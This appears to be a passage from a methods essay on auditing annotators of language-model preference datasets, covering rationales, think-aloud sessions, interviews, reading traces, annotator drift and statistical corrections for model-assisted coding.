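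An average effect of zero can also hide real effects on individuals. If half the participants want help with urgent emails and the other half prefer to write those themselves, urgency matters to everyone and the effects cancel out. Lai and colleagues did compare each person's ranking with that person's choices, but 15 choices per person is very few for estimating four weights.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, collected far more data per person. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average within-person correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Excluding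 people who had relied on a single attribute lowered these correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* explains that people can report their reasons accurately without introspection, by inferring them from their own behaviour or from common sense. Morris and colleagues therefore showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for guessing the weights accurately. These observers did worse than the participants, so the participants probably had some inside knowledge.

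Morris and colleagues also suggest why studies from the 1970s and 1980s found that people had less insight into their own choices. Many of those studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, but only about 40% of Morris and colleagues' participants did. The rest used shortcuts, and a researcher who fits the wrong model to someone's choices will conclude that the person is mistaken about how they made them.

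Annotators work under less favourable conditions than the participants in Morris and colleagues' study, who saw a table of labelled attributes for the homes and rated how much weight they gave each one. An annotator faces two long texts with no such table, makes one choice and writes whatever comes to mind. The study's attributes also excluded things like position on the screen, which people rarely think of as a reason. The results are good evidence that people know which of several visible, named criteria they used, but no evidence that they would notice the influence of something they were not asked about.

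Auditors can run a small version of this test on any dataset with annotator IDs. Suppose one annotator cites brevity in 30 of 50 rationales and another never does. On 50 further pairs, whose rationales the coder has not read, the first chooses the shorter response 35 times and the second 22 times. The difference of 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 7–45) would suggest that the first annotator's stated preference for brevity reflects a real tendency.

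### Personal style and hidden differences

Annotators also explain themselves in recognisable ways. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of four annotators had produced a label and explanation in a natural language inference dataset. It was right 57.3% of the time from a single example, compared with 25% by chance, and 96.4% of the time when it averaged 50 examples from the same person.

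This stability makes it unlikely that annotators write down reasons at random. It doesn't show that the reasons are true, because much of what the classifier picked up could be writing habits, and someone could confabulate in a consistent style. One annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another used the most first-person phrases and hedges such as "might". These habits are another reason for a coder to report how many annotators use a code as well as how many rationales contain it.

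Riedler and colleagues found that annotators can keep the same label but change their reason for it. Five annotators judged whether a statement followed from a short text, and later judged the same statement against the photograph that the text described. The researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair written by one annotator, from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 157 pairs the annotator kept the label but gave a different reason, and in 234 the annotator kept the label and gave much the same reason. So the reason changed in about 40% of the pairs where the annotator kept the label and gave a clear reason. A second coder checked 101 of the pairs and agreed well with the first (kappa of 0.74).

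The photograph contained new information, so these annotators were justified in changing their reasons, and the 40% doesn't measure confabulation. The figure also comes from items chosen because judgments on them had shifted. It does show that a label can stay the same while the reasons for it change. For example, an annotator who prefers the same response before and after a factual correction may have chosen it first for accuracy and then for tone, and the preference dataset would record no change.

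### What to conclude from a coded rationale

Rationales are strongest as evidence of the criteria that annotators can put into words and are willing to share with the client. They are therefore useful for learning what annotators took "helpful" to mean, even if some are rationalisations. They are much weaker evidence of what caused a particular choice, and even weaker evidence that an unmentioned criterion had no effect.

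Before counting criteria, an auditor can borrow Wu's coding method without the deception. A coder reads a rationale with the response numbers removed, sees the two responses in random order, and guesses which one the annotator preferred. If the coder can't tell, the rationale is too generic to explain the choice. If the coder picks the wrong response, the annotator may have clicked the wrong button or misdescribed the text. Reporting the share of rationales with each outcome helps readers judge how much the remaining rationales can support.

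To establish what caused annotators' choices, an auditor has to change the responses. Suppose an auditor takes 200 pairs of equally good responses, picks one response in each pair at random, and adds a sentence that repeats something it already says. A different annotator judges each pair. If the padded response wins 124 times, or 62% (95% confidence interval 55–68%), the extra length probably influenced the choices. If only eight annotators mention length, the others may still be describing criteria they sincerely hold, but a developer who relied on their rationales would miss the bias towards longer answers.

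## Observing annotators at work: think-aloud sessions, interviews and reading traces

An experiment with padded responses can show that length sways annotators, but not how. Some may notice the extra sentence and take it as a sign of effort, while others may skim both responses and pick the one that looks fuller. To find out, an auditor has to watch annotators as they label, or question them while they still remember the task.

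| Method | What the annotator does | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud protocol | Says whatever comes to mind while choosing | What the annotator considered, and in what order | Thoughts too quick or habitual to put into words |
| Cognitive interview | Answers questions about how they understood the task | What they took a word like "helpful" to mean | Whether they use that meaning when nobody asks |
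| Later recall | Explains a choice from memory | How they account for the choice now | Steps they have forgotten |
| Reading trace | Labels while software records the mouse or eyes | Which text they looked at, and for how long | Why they looked at it |

The original annotators are the best people to observe. Newcomers who follow the same instructions can show how people interpret the task, but they can't explain someone else's labels.

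### Running a think-aloud session

The auditor first has to make clear that the annotator should voice thoughts rather than give reasons. *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, a study of programmers, asked participants to say everything that passed through their minds, including when they were confused or searching for something. *(How) Do pre-service teachers use YouTube features* (2023) told trainee teachers not to organise their thoughts before speaking and to imagine they were alone in the room.

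Most people need practice at thinking aloud, because they are used to explaining themselves to a listener. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend simple warm-up tasks such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Thinking aloud should produce fragments like "carry the 2" and "one forty four" rather than an explanation of how to multiply. Annotators can then practice on one or two response pairs.

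During the session, the auditor records the annotator's voice and screen and speaks only when the annotator has been silent for a while, often 20 seconds. In *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review of how such methods affect people, Double and Birney (2019) report that researchers are usually advised only to remind participants to keep talking. "Keep talking" is therefore a safer prompt than "What are you thinking?", which the programming study used, and much safer than "Why do you prefer that one?"

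Afterwards the auditor transcribes the recording, splits it into segments that each contain one idea, and has coders sort the segments. For the basil pair, an invented transcript might look like this:

| Segment | Code |
|---|---|
| "Keeps wilting, okay" | Reads the prompt |
| "Water it every morning, that's clear" | Praises clarity |
| "Sorry to hear that, yeah, yeah" | Reads the second response |
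| "They'll want the one that answers" | Guesses what the client wants |
| "First one" | Chooses |

The guess about the client would probably not appear in a written rationale. The annotator never mentions that overwatering can make basil wilt. The auditor shouldn't conclude that the thought never occurred, because Ericsson and Simon acknowledge that such recordings are often incomplete. The coders shouldn't know the annotator's choice, just as when they code pairs, so the auditor hides the last segment from them.

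Coding think-aloud recordings takes a long time. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two researchers each needed about eight and a quarter hours to code 50 recordings of people solving arithmetic puzzles, or ten minutes per recording. At that pace, coding 20 pairs from each of 12 annotators would take 40 hours. A short list of codes should be faster to apply than the study's scheme, which mapped every step of a calculation.

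### Asking what the instruction meant

An annotator who thinks aloud may repeatedly say "this one's more helpful" without explaining what "helpful" means to them. Cognitive interviewing, which survey researchers use to test questionnaires, addresses this by adding follow-up questions. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) lists what such interviews check: whether people understand a question, can remember what they need to answer it, can fit their answer to the scale, and feel comfortable giving it.

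For preference labelling, useful probes include "What did you take 'harmful' to cover here?", "Whose view of harm were you using?" and "What would have made this *much* better instead of *slightly* better?" Annotators' comfort with giving an answer also matters, because someone with no preference may feel that choosing a tie would look lazy.

*The Serendiptionnaire* (2026) summarises the methodologist Gordon Willis's distinction between two aims for these interviews. Descriptive interviews document how people understand a question, while reparative interviews also try to bring that understanding closer to what the researcher meant. A developer who is still writing the instructions needs reparative interviews, but an auditor of a finished dataset needs descriptive ones, because correcting the annotators' understanding of "harmful" during the interview would hide the interpretation that produced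 the labels.

*EmpathiSEr* (2025), which tested a questionnaire on six software practitioners, notes that cognitive interviews give limited insight when people judge automatically. An annotator who rejects a garbled response at a glance may have nothing to report, and further questions will only encourage them to invent a reason.

A probing question can also change the annotator's next choice. For example, someone who has just defined "helpful" as "accurate" may start checking facts. It therefore makes sense to have the annotator label some pairs in silence, then some while thinking aloud, and to ask probing questions only at the end.

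### Why some reports deserve more trust than others

Ericsson and Simon first set out their theory of spoken reports in 1980, when many psychologists distrusted anything people said about their own minds. They describe thinking as a sequence of thoughts, each of which briefly holds a person's attention. Putting the current thought into words takes time but need not change which thought comes next.

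Explaining is different because the explanation is not already in the person's mind. They have to work out how one thought led to another, find words a listener will understand, and correct themselves when they are unclear. According to Ericsson and Simon, this pushes people towards more orderly strategies that are easier to communicate. An annotator might think "Too long, skip" while reading, whereas "I preferred the first because it was more concise" is more likely to be a sentence composed for the auditor.

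People also leave out detail when they recall a choice later. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke while making a decision produced more segments and revealed more of their intermediate steps than people who reported afterwards. Asking afterwards also risks choice blindness.

People who are asked to think aloud can easily start explaining their answers instead. Healthcare Economist's *think aloud a tool for experimental economists* (2009) describes research by Ryan, Watson and Entwistle in which people thought aloud while answering a series of choice questions. One unemployed participant said that a price of £48 had mattered at first, but that as the questions went on "the cost was coming out of the equation". This is valuable because an economist would otherwise have taken the later answers as evidence that the participant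 didn't mind paying. But the participant was summarizing ten questions in retrospect. Remarks about cost on the early questions, followed by silence about it on the later ones, would be stronger evidence of this change.

### Whether talking changes performance

The theory predicts that people who think aloud will do as well as people who work in silence, while people who explain themselves will do differently. In 1980, only a handful of experiments supported the first part of this prediction. In *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies that compared people who spoke with a matching group who did not, with nearly 3,500 participants in total.

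The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In two groups of equal size, that correlation would correspond to success rates of about 48.5% with thinking aloud and 51.5% without. Participants who had to describe or explain their thinking did significantly better than silent ones. Every kind of spoken report tended to slow participants down.

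Ericsson helped test his own theory, so later evidence from other researchers is useful. Wurgaft and colleagues asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Another 60 people played without that instruction. On the same puzzles, the think-aloud group solved 49% and the silent group solved 53% (p = 0.067). The think-aloud group also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds against 117.7 (p = 0.008).

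With groups of equal size, a gap of four percentage points corresponds to a correlation of about −0.04, which is very close to the earlier average. The three-minute limit on each puzzle may explain some of the gap, because slower players would have run out of time more often. Talking did not noticeably change which puzzles people found hard. The success rates for individual puzzles correlated at 0.79 between the talking and silent groups, and at 0.83 between two halves of the talking group.

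Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the puzzle, even though the software checked every 20 seconds whether participants were speaking and prompted quiet ones to say more. They could not make a matching exclusion from the silent group, so the groups they compared may differ in more than whether people talked.

Even when the average effect is near zero, thinking aloud can also have larger effects on particular people or tasks. Double and Birney describe an experiment in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on a test of abstract pattern puzzles by the equivalent of 11 IQ points. It had no such effect on younger adults or on the other tasks in the study.

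Even a rating scale can alter performance. In another experiment in the review, rating their confidence after each puzzle helped people who were already confident in their reasoning and hurt those who were not. Replacing the word "confident" with "likely" weakened the effect. An auditor who adds a confidence question that the original annotators never saw may therefore change the behavior of the annotators being observed, even before they start thinking aloud.

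### Why preferences are a harder case

Researchers can tell when thinking aloud makes people worse at puzzles or arithmetic, because those tasks have right answers. Preference labels can't be checked this way, so if thinking aloud makes an annotator favour the response whose merits are easier to name, that choice may look just as sensible as the one they would have made silently.

The risk is greatest for preferences that annotators form on the spot, which Ghafouri and colleagues say is common in the value judgments that matter most for alignment. An annotator forming a preference can settle on whatever thinking aloud makes prominent, whereas someone solving a new arithmetic puzzle still has to follow the rules of arithmetic. Plain thinking aloud may do less harm than the task in the jam experiment, because annotators don't have to analyze their reasons.

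Studies of choices between options give some reassurance that thinking aloud does not change how people decide. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* compared thinking aloud with a computer record of the information people opened. Talking slowed people down but did not change how much information they looked at, the order they looked at it in, or the accuracy of their judgments.

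Two studies had language models analyse what people said about choices between gambles. In *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, which has 44,038 transcripts, the spoken thoughts predicted choices better than standard psychological models. *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* found that the reasons people gave fitted their choices in 95% of trials. Both results link what people said to what they chose, but they don't show that the same people would have made the same choices in silence. A remark such as "I'll play it safe" may also state a decision without revealing how the speaker reached it.

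There appears to be no published study in which people think aloud while labelling preference pairs for a language model. Testing for reactivity, meaning whether thinking aloud changes people's choices, would be straightforward but would need a fairly large group. Suppose 40 annotators label 30 pairs while thinking aloud and 40 others label the same pairs in silence, and the first group chooses the longer response 60% of the time and the second 55%. If every choice were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 9 percentage points. With a correlation of only 0.05 between choices by the same person, it would widen to roughly −1 to 11. That range includes zero, so even 80 people would be too few to establish whether thinking aloud had an effect.

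Being watched, like thinking aloud, can affect how annotators answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators changed their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. An auditor should therefore explain the purpose of the labels to annotators the same way the developer originally did.

### What reading traces show

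Software can track what annotators read without asking them to say anything. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, researchers at the University of Minnesota recruited 300 people to label 1,000 pairs from the helpful part of HH, with three people per pair. The text was blurred except where the mouse pointed, so mouse movements showed roughly what each person was reading.

Annotators went back to an earlier part of the text in 54% of trials. They re-read the response they chose in 38.4% of trials, the prompt in 26.1% and the rejected response in 25.4%. They returned to the prompt slightly more often than to the rejected response, although the researchers describe annotators as rarely revisiting the prompt. Among annotators who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, perhaps to confirm the decision.

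The annotators also skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially the rejected one. On average, they skipped about 22 words in the rejected response and 16 in the chosen one. Many people seem to decide partway through. This is reasonable if one response is plainly bad, but an annotator who stops early can't object to a false claim in the final paragraph. An auditor could test this by putting the same factual error in the first sentence of a response for half of the annotators and in the last sentence for the other half, then comparing how often each half rejects the response.

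Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other (p = 0.001). Switching back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed (p = 0.002), and they read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. One explanation is that people check their choice once when a pair is easy but keep comparing the responses when it is hard.

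These links are too weak for judging individual labels. If the tests cover all of the roughly 3,000 possible pairings of annotators, the correlation between re-reading and agreement is about 0.06. The pairings also aren't independent, because when three people choose between two responses, at least two of them must agree. A developer who discarded labels from slow readers would mostly discard labels on difficult pairs of responses.

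A reading trace doesn't record why an annotator preferred a response. In one example from the study, a user asks for interesting flavourings to mix with beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other digresses into the history of condiments and says that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The annotator spent a long time on the remark about mayonnaise, then chose that response as more helpful. They may have found it funny, misread the question or clicked the wrong side. The mouse data fit all three explanations, and asking the annotator would have been the quickest way to choose between them.

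The method may also affect how people read. In a pilot with 68 survey responses, 20 people mentioned the mouse tracking. Seven complained, mainly because it slowed them down, and eight liked it, some because seeing only a little text at a time helped them concentrate. The researchers did not compare these annotators with others who saw the same pairs without the blur.

Traces are particularly useful for checking what annotators report about themselves. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six annotators employed at Google tried a new screen that let them highlight words. All six wrote that highlighting was useful, but according to the logs, one of them never highlighted anything. Gooding and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have felt they needed to praise the tool to protect their jobs. The same pressure could affect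 annotators' answers when an interviewer asks whether they read every response to the end.

### Asking annotators to reflect on their own position

Reflexive annotating deliberately influences the annotator's judgment, which the methods so far try to avoid. Annotators consider how their positionality bears on a judgment as they make it. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried this with 30 crowdworkers and later interviewed five of them.

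The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability and considered how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted passages, tagged each one with a part of their identity and explained the connection. The task took 32 minutes on average. The workers rated each text separately, so the task didn't produce preference pairs.

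The answers contained information that a form about age and nationality would not collect. One Black woman tagged her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and her ethnicity when she criticised the beauty product. The beauty advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One woman wrote that this made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough.

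The interviews filled gaps in the written reasons. One participant had highlighted a passage about including women's input without writing whether she approved, so a coder working only from the text would have had to guess. She explained in the interview that her approval had seemed too obvious to write down.

The reflection brought back painful memories for some participants, and one described feeling guilty about advantages she had had as a white person. Others gave very short answers, such as "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret these as a decision to withdraw from a demanding task, but haste or confusion could also explain them.

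The study shows what people can say about their identity when prompted, but not how much identity shapes ordinary labels, because the interface required an identity tag for each passage and no group rated the texts without reflecting. One participant called the job advertisement "very fair" and later noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilinguals. She may have reached a better judgment, or she may have found a fault because the task kept prompting her to look for one.

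### The AXLE experiment

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) included a comparison group in *Activating the Annotator*. They recruited 104 people to rate short invented posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful". Each person rated ten posts, for a total of 1,040 labels. The researchers made the posts ambiguous so that a reader's background would be likely to affect their rating. One post reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

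Before labelling, 60 participants went through a procedure called AXLE. They read about a local dispute, then talked to a language model about their own experiences for up to five turns. The model turned the conversation into a first-person story, which stayed available while they rated the posts. The other 44 went straight to the ratings.

| Measure | Without AXLE | With AXLE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm rating (1–5) | 2.78 | 3.12 |
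| Posts rated "clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Posts rated "not harmful" | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| Spread of ratings for a post (entropy, in bits) | 1.88 | 2.05 |

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives a post the same rating and about 2.32 when the ratings are spread evenly over all five options.

Munir and colleagues conclude that AXLE revealed existing differences. They accept that the higher harm ratings could also be a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and respond accordingly. A long conversation about personal experience, followed by posts on the same subject, makes that fairly easy to guess. Their main argument against this explanation is that agreement fell, when it should have risen if the procedure had simply taught people the expected answer.

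That argument holds only if everyone follows the hint. Suppose ten people would all rate a post 2. After a hint that the post is harmful, five of them move to 4 and the other five stay at 2. The mean rises from 2 to 3, and the entropy of the ratings rises from 0 to 1 bit. A hint that only some people follow can therefore raise ratings and lower agreement.

The results differ by subject. For posts about religion, the mean harm rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread stayed roughly the same, which is consistent with a demand effect. For posts about gender, the mean barely changed (2.94 to 2.88), but entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits. Individual ratings moved in both directions, which fits the researchers' explanation much better. Each of these two groups has only six to ten posts. On the immigration posts, which more than half of the participants rated, agreement was slightly higher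 with AXLE, at 0.096 against 0.082.

The written reasons changed too. In a sample of 240 rationales from 24 people, those who had used AXLE drew on their own experience, group membership or familiarity with a kind of rhetoric in 50.8% of cases, compared with 20.8% for the others. But the procedure had asked them to talk about these things. Two of the twelve AXLE users in the sample ended all ten of their rationales with the same sentence, which looks more like compliance than reflection. Five of the twelve model-written stories that the researchers checked contained something the participant's words did not support, so some people labelled posts with an inaccurate account of their own lives beside them.

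The experiment is good evidence that what happens before labelling can change harm ratings. It doesn't establish that the new ratings are closer to what annotators believe. In a better test, researchers would tell some AXLE users that earlier readers had found most of the posts harmless. If those users' harm ratings still rose, a demand effect would be a less likely explanation.

The effect on preference pairs could also be quite different. If reflection makes both responses in a pair seem 0.34 points more harmful, the annotator will still choose the same one. The label changes only when reflection affects one response more than the other. In an audit of existing data, annotators who gave labels after a conversation like this would be answering a different question from the one the original annotators faced.

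### How annotators change with practice

Months of labelling can change how someone reads. An auditor who interviews an experienced annotator will hear about their current habits, which may not match the standards they applied in their first week.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of annotation on annotators by having 25 people label 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again. In each dialogue, someone tries to influence a teenager, and the annotators marked which of 20 techniques they saw, such as flattery. The group included psychologists, communication experts, educators, parents and adolescents.

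The total number of techniques that people marked hardly changed (1,821 and 1,816), so an auditor who compared only the totals would have missed that, on average, just 65% of the original marks for a technique remained after the second round. Flattery was fairly stable at 74.5%, while the figure for "liking", a vaguer category, was only 40.8%.

Annotators became faster, from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes per dialogue, and more certain of their answers, but agreement between them barely changed (alpha went from 0.319 to 0.327). Growing certainty is therefore poor evidence that a group is converging on a shared standard.

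Markiewicz and colleagues interviewed five annotators, one from each group. They described reading irony as manipulation the second time, or finding hidden intentions in remarks they had previously considered neutral. Most felt faster and more confident, but one found the later texts more ambiguous and spent longer on them. The annotators could not fully explain some of the changes they noticed. Five interviews are enough to show that people experienced the work differently, but too few to establish the range of their experiences.

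The researchers interpret the changes as growing competence. People wrote fuller descriptions of the consequences of giving in, and experts improved most on this measure. But there were no correct answers to check the labels against, and someone who has spent weeks looking for manipulation may start to see it where there is none. The researchers also found that second-round labels made slightly better training examples for language models, but they tested the models on dialogues the same people had labelled in the middle two weeks. Second-round labels could match those labels better simply because both sets reflect habits the annotators had formed with practice.

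If a preference dataset has timestamps and annotator IDs, the auditor can prepare for an interview by choosing ten pairs the annotator labelled in the first week and ten from the most recent week. The annotator labels all 20 again in silence, without seeing the old labels. If they reverse six of the early choices but only one of the recent ones, their standards may have changed, and the interview can concentrate on those six pairs. The auditor should ask what the annotator sees in them now before revealing the earlier choices, because someone who knows they have changed their mind will try to explain why.

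## Using language models to extend the coding

In the earlier plan, an auditor reads 500 of 10,000 pairs and never sees the other 9,500. A language model can apply the codebook to all 10,000 at little cost. It will make mistakes, but the pairs that people have also coded show how often and in which direction. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. People read pairs, write the codebook and test it on one another.
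2. They code a random sample without seeing the model's codes.
3. The model codes every pair in the dataset, including those in the sample.
4. The auditor compares the two sets of codes for the sample and uses the differences to correct the model's percentages.

A model can also help with the first step, but people still need to read the data. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes building a codebook from messages between schoolteachers and an AI platform. Models suggested labels, and researchers decided which ones to merge. When three trained coders applied the codebook to 2,560 new messages, they added five codes that the earlier phases had missed.

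Neither a human coder nor the model should have access to the annotator's preference when coding the responses. For a public dataset such as HH, leaving the label out of the prompt may not be enough, because the labels may have been in the model's training data. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) make "no training leakage" a condition for valid conclusions when researchers use a model to predict outcomes from text.

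### Why 90% accuracy can give the wrong percentage

As with human coders, false alarms matter most when a category is rare. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 responses (5%) flatter the user, and that a model correctly labels 90% of the flattering responses (its sensitivity) and 90% of the others (its specificity). It will correctly mark 450 responses as flattering and incorrectly mark another 950, for a total of 1,400, or 14%, nearly three times the true share.

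Now suppose people code a random 300 of these responses, with this result:

| | Model: flattery | Model: no flattery |
|---|---|---|
| **People: flattery** | 16 | 2 |
| **People: no flattery** | 29 | 253 |

People found flattery in 18 responses and the model in 45, so the model's share is too high by 27 out of 300, or nine percentage points. If a code counts as 1 when a coder applies it and 0 otherwise, the correction is:

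corrected share = model's share in the whole dataset + average of (human code − model code) in the sample

This gives 14% − 9% = 5%. Each of the 300 responses represents about 33 in the dataset, so the 27 surplus marks in the sample represent 900 in the whole. This correction is the simplest form of design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues developed for social scientists in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). It works however biased the model is, as long as the auditor knows each response's probability of being sampled and none is zero. The auditor can therefore use a stratified sample, but not a handful of responses picked because they look suspicious.

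The corrected figure isn't necessarily more precise than the human codes alone. The 300 human codes give 6%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. The corrected 5% has a margin of 3.5 points, because the model's many false alarms add more noise than information. Prediction-powered inference, a closely related method, deals with this by giving the model a weight, λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes it out in a form equivalent to this:

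corrected share = λ × model's share in the rest of the dataset + average of (human code − λ × model code) in the sample

With λ = 0 the auditor ignores the model, and with λ = 1 the result is almost the same as before. The best λ here is about 0.35, which gives an estimate of 5.6% and a margin of 2.3 points. The 300 human codes then carry as much information as about 410 would without the model. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probability for each code, instead of only its final yes or no, can also help.

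A model's errors can mislead an auditor even if the auditor only wants to compare preferred and rejected responses. Suppose the same model wrongly marks 15% of long responses as flattery but only 5% of short ones, and that 60% of preferred responses are long, compared with 40% of rejected ones. If flattery is equally common in both groups, at 5%, the model will still mark about 15% of preferred responses and 13% of rejected ones as flattery. With 10,000 pairs, that difference is well outside the margin of error, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that annotators reward flattery. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

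Newer versions of the correction let the auditor stop collecting human codes as soon as the estimate is precise enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests one such version on news headlines, 55% of which contained misinformation, using three cheap current models as coders. This version needed 616 human codes for an interval ten percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed 742. An ordinary random sample of about 380 headlines would give an interval that narrow without any model, but only if the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. For an audit with a set budget, the older methods are probably the better choice.

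### The classifier in the HH audit

Chehbouni and colleagues used a model to extend their coding of HH from about 4,200 conversations to all 42,000 preferred ones in the harmless part. They trained BERT on the hand-coded conversations, holding out a tenth of them, about 420, for testing. They report an accuracy of 81% for harmful conversations, 79% for unhelpful ones and 52% for acceptable ones. They also tried prompting Llama 3 70B, a larger model, with a few examples, but found the output too noisy to use.

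These figures presumably mean that the classifier recognised 52% of the conversations that people had coded as acceptable. Only about 50 of the 420 test conversations would have been acceptable, so the 52% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39–65%.

The effect on the rarest category could be large. If 11.8% of the 42,000 conversations are acceptable, the classifier correctly labels about 2,600 of them. It also mislabels about 7,400 harmful and unhelpful conversations. The estimated share of acceptable conversations could therefore range from 6%, if none of those 7,400 are labeled acceptable, to 24%, if all of them are.

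Chehbouni and colleagues say that the classifier's overall distribution resembles the one they found by hand. The classifier missed 2,400 acceptable conversations, so for its acceptable share to come out near 12%, it must have wrongly marked about 2,400 others as acceptable. The percentage would be right even though nearly half of the conversations marked acceptable were errors. A developer who kept only the conversations marked acceptable for training would get a very mixed set.

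The classifier does little to improve the estimate of the percentage itself. The 4,200 human codes already give a margin of about one point for the acceptable category, and by the calculation above, combining them with the classifier would reduce that margin by only about a tenth. The human codes also limit the classifier's measured accuracy. Two of the researchers agreed on about 70% of conversations, while the classifier matched the human codes about 77% of the time. Its rate can be higher because a classifier trained on several people's codes can average out some of their individual errors.

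Chehbouni and colleagues then ran the same classifier on the answers that BeaverTails labels harmless, and it marked 19% as unhelpful. This figure is much less reliable, because they report no hand-coded sample from BeaverTails and the classifier's error rates may differ there. Coding 200 of those answers by hand would have been enough for a rough correction. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than BERT, but the auditor would still need a hand-coded sample to check.

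### When an expert prefers the model's codes

All these corrections assume that the human codes are right. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues tested that assumption in *Agreement Is Not Quality* (July 2026), using the teachers' 72-code codebook. Three trained people and five models coded the 2,560 messages. Because a message could have several codes, the researchers measured the overlap between two coders by dividing the number of codes both gave a message by the number at least one of them gave. Average overlap was 0.52 between people but only 0.30 between people and models, which would usually count against the models.

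An education researcher with teaching experience then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In 555 of these pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The researcher chose a winner in 515, preferring the person's codes 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times (48.5%). Results differed widely by model. Claude Opus 4.8 won 58.8% of its comparisons with people, and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37.3%.

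Liu and colleagues used the expert's choices and the overlap figures to divide up the codes:

- Models can handle six codes with little or no review, such as "grading".
- Models did better than people on twelve. When a model applied "inquiry and deep questions" and a person didn't, or the reverse, the expert sided with the model's use of the code 65% of the time and with the person's 23% of the time.
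- Fifteen need people. For "tiered scaffolding", which means adapting work to students' levels, the figures were 27% for models and 86% for people.
- Sixteen suit triage, in which the auditor accepts the codes a model is confident about and has people check the rest.

The other 23 codes are in none of these groups. The usefulness of triage also depends on the model. Claude Opus agreed with people on 17% of its least confident codes and 83% of its most confident ones. GPT-4o never reported a confidence above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would send all of its codes to people.

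The overall result is better supported than the division of codes into groups. The expert compared whole sets of codes, so a code could gain or lose support because of other codes in its set. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed comparisons. With nine comparisons from people and nine from models, a gap of at least 33 percentage points would appear about 24% of the time even if the expert had no real preference. Many codes may therefore be in the wrong group.

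The expert's choices resemble a small preference dataset with one annotator and no rationales, and they raise the same doubts. The three models that did best assigned an average of between 1.64 and 2.10 codes per message, compared with 1.52 for people. GPT-4o left 40.7% of messages without a code and won only 39.8% of its comparisons. A simple preference for more codes per message could explain some of this ranking.

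Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared a bias towards applying some codes too narrowly. They may be right, but the coders had agreed on rules for borderline cases during three rounds of practice without the expert. If they had decided to apply "unit planning" narrowly, the expert's broader reading is a different rule and doesn't show that they made mistakes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the coders. An auditor who borrows the method should give two or three experts the codebook's rules, ask them about one code at a time, and repeat some comparisons to see whether they make the same choices.

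### Better instructions and repeated runs

Part of the gap between models and people may come from the prompt. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, an October 2026 study of a procedure they call Smart Coder, had GPT-4.1 score interviews with mathematics teachers. Each interview got a score of 0, 1 or 2 on four themes. The researchers compared the scores with those that two experts had agreed on, first using their original prompt and then one they had refined by clarifying the rules and changing the examples. For 60 interviews that they had not used to write the prompts, Cohen's kappa was as follows:

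| Prompt | Original, one run | Original, ten runs | Refined, one run | Refined, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Examples and step-by-step reasoning | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

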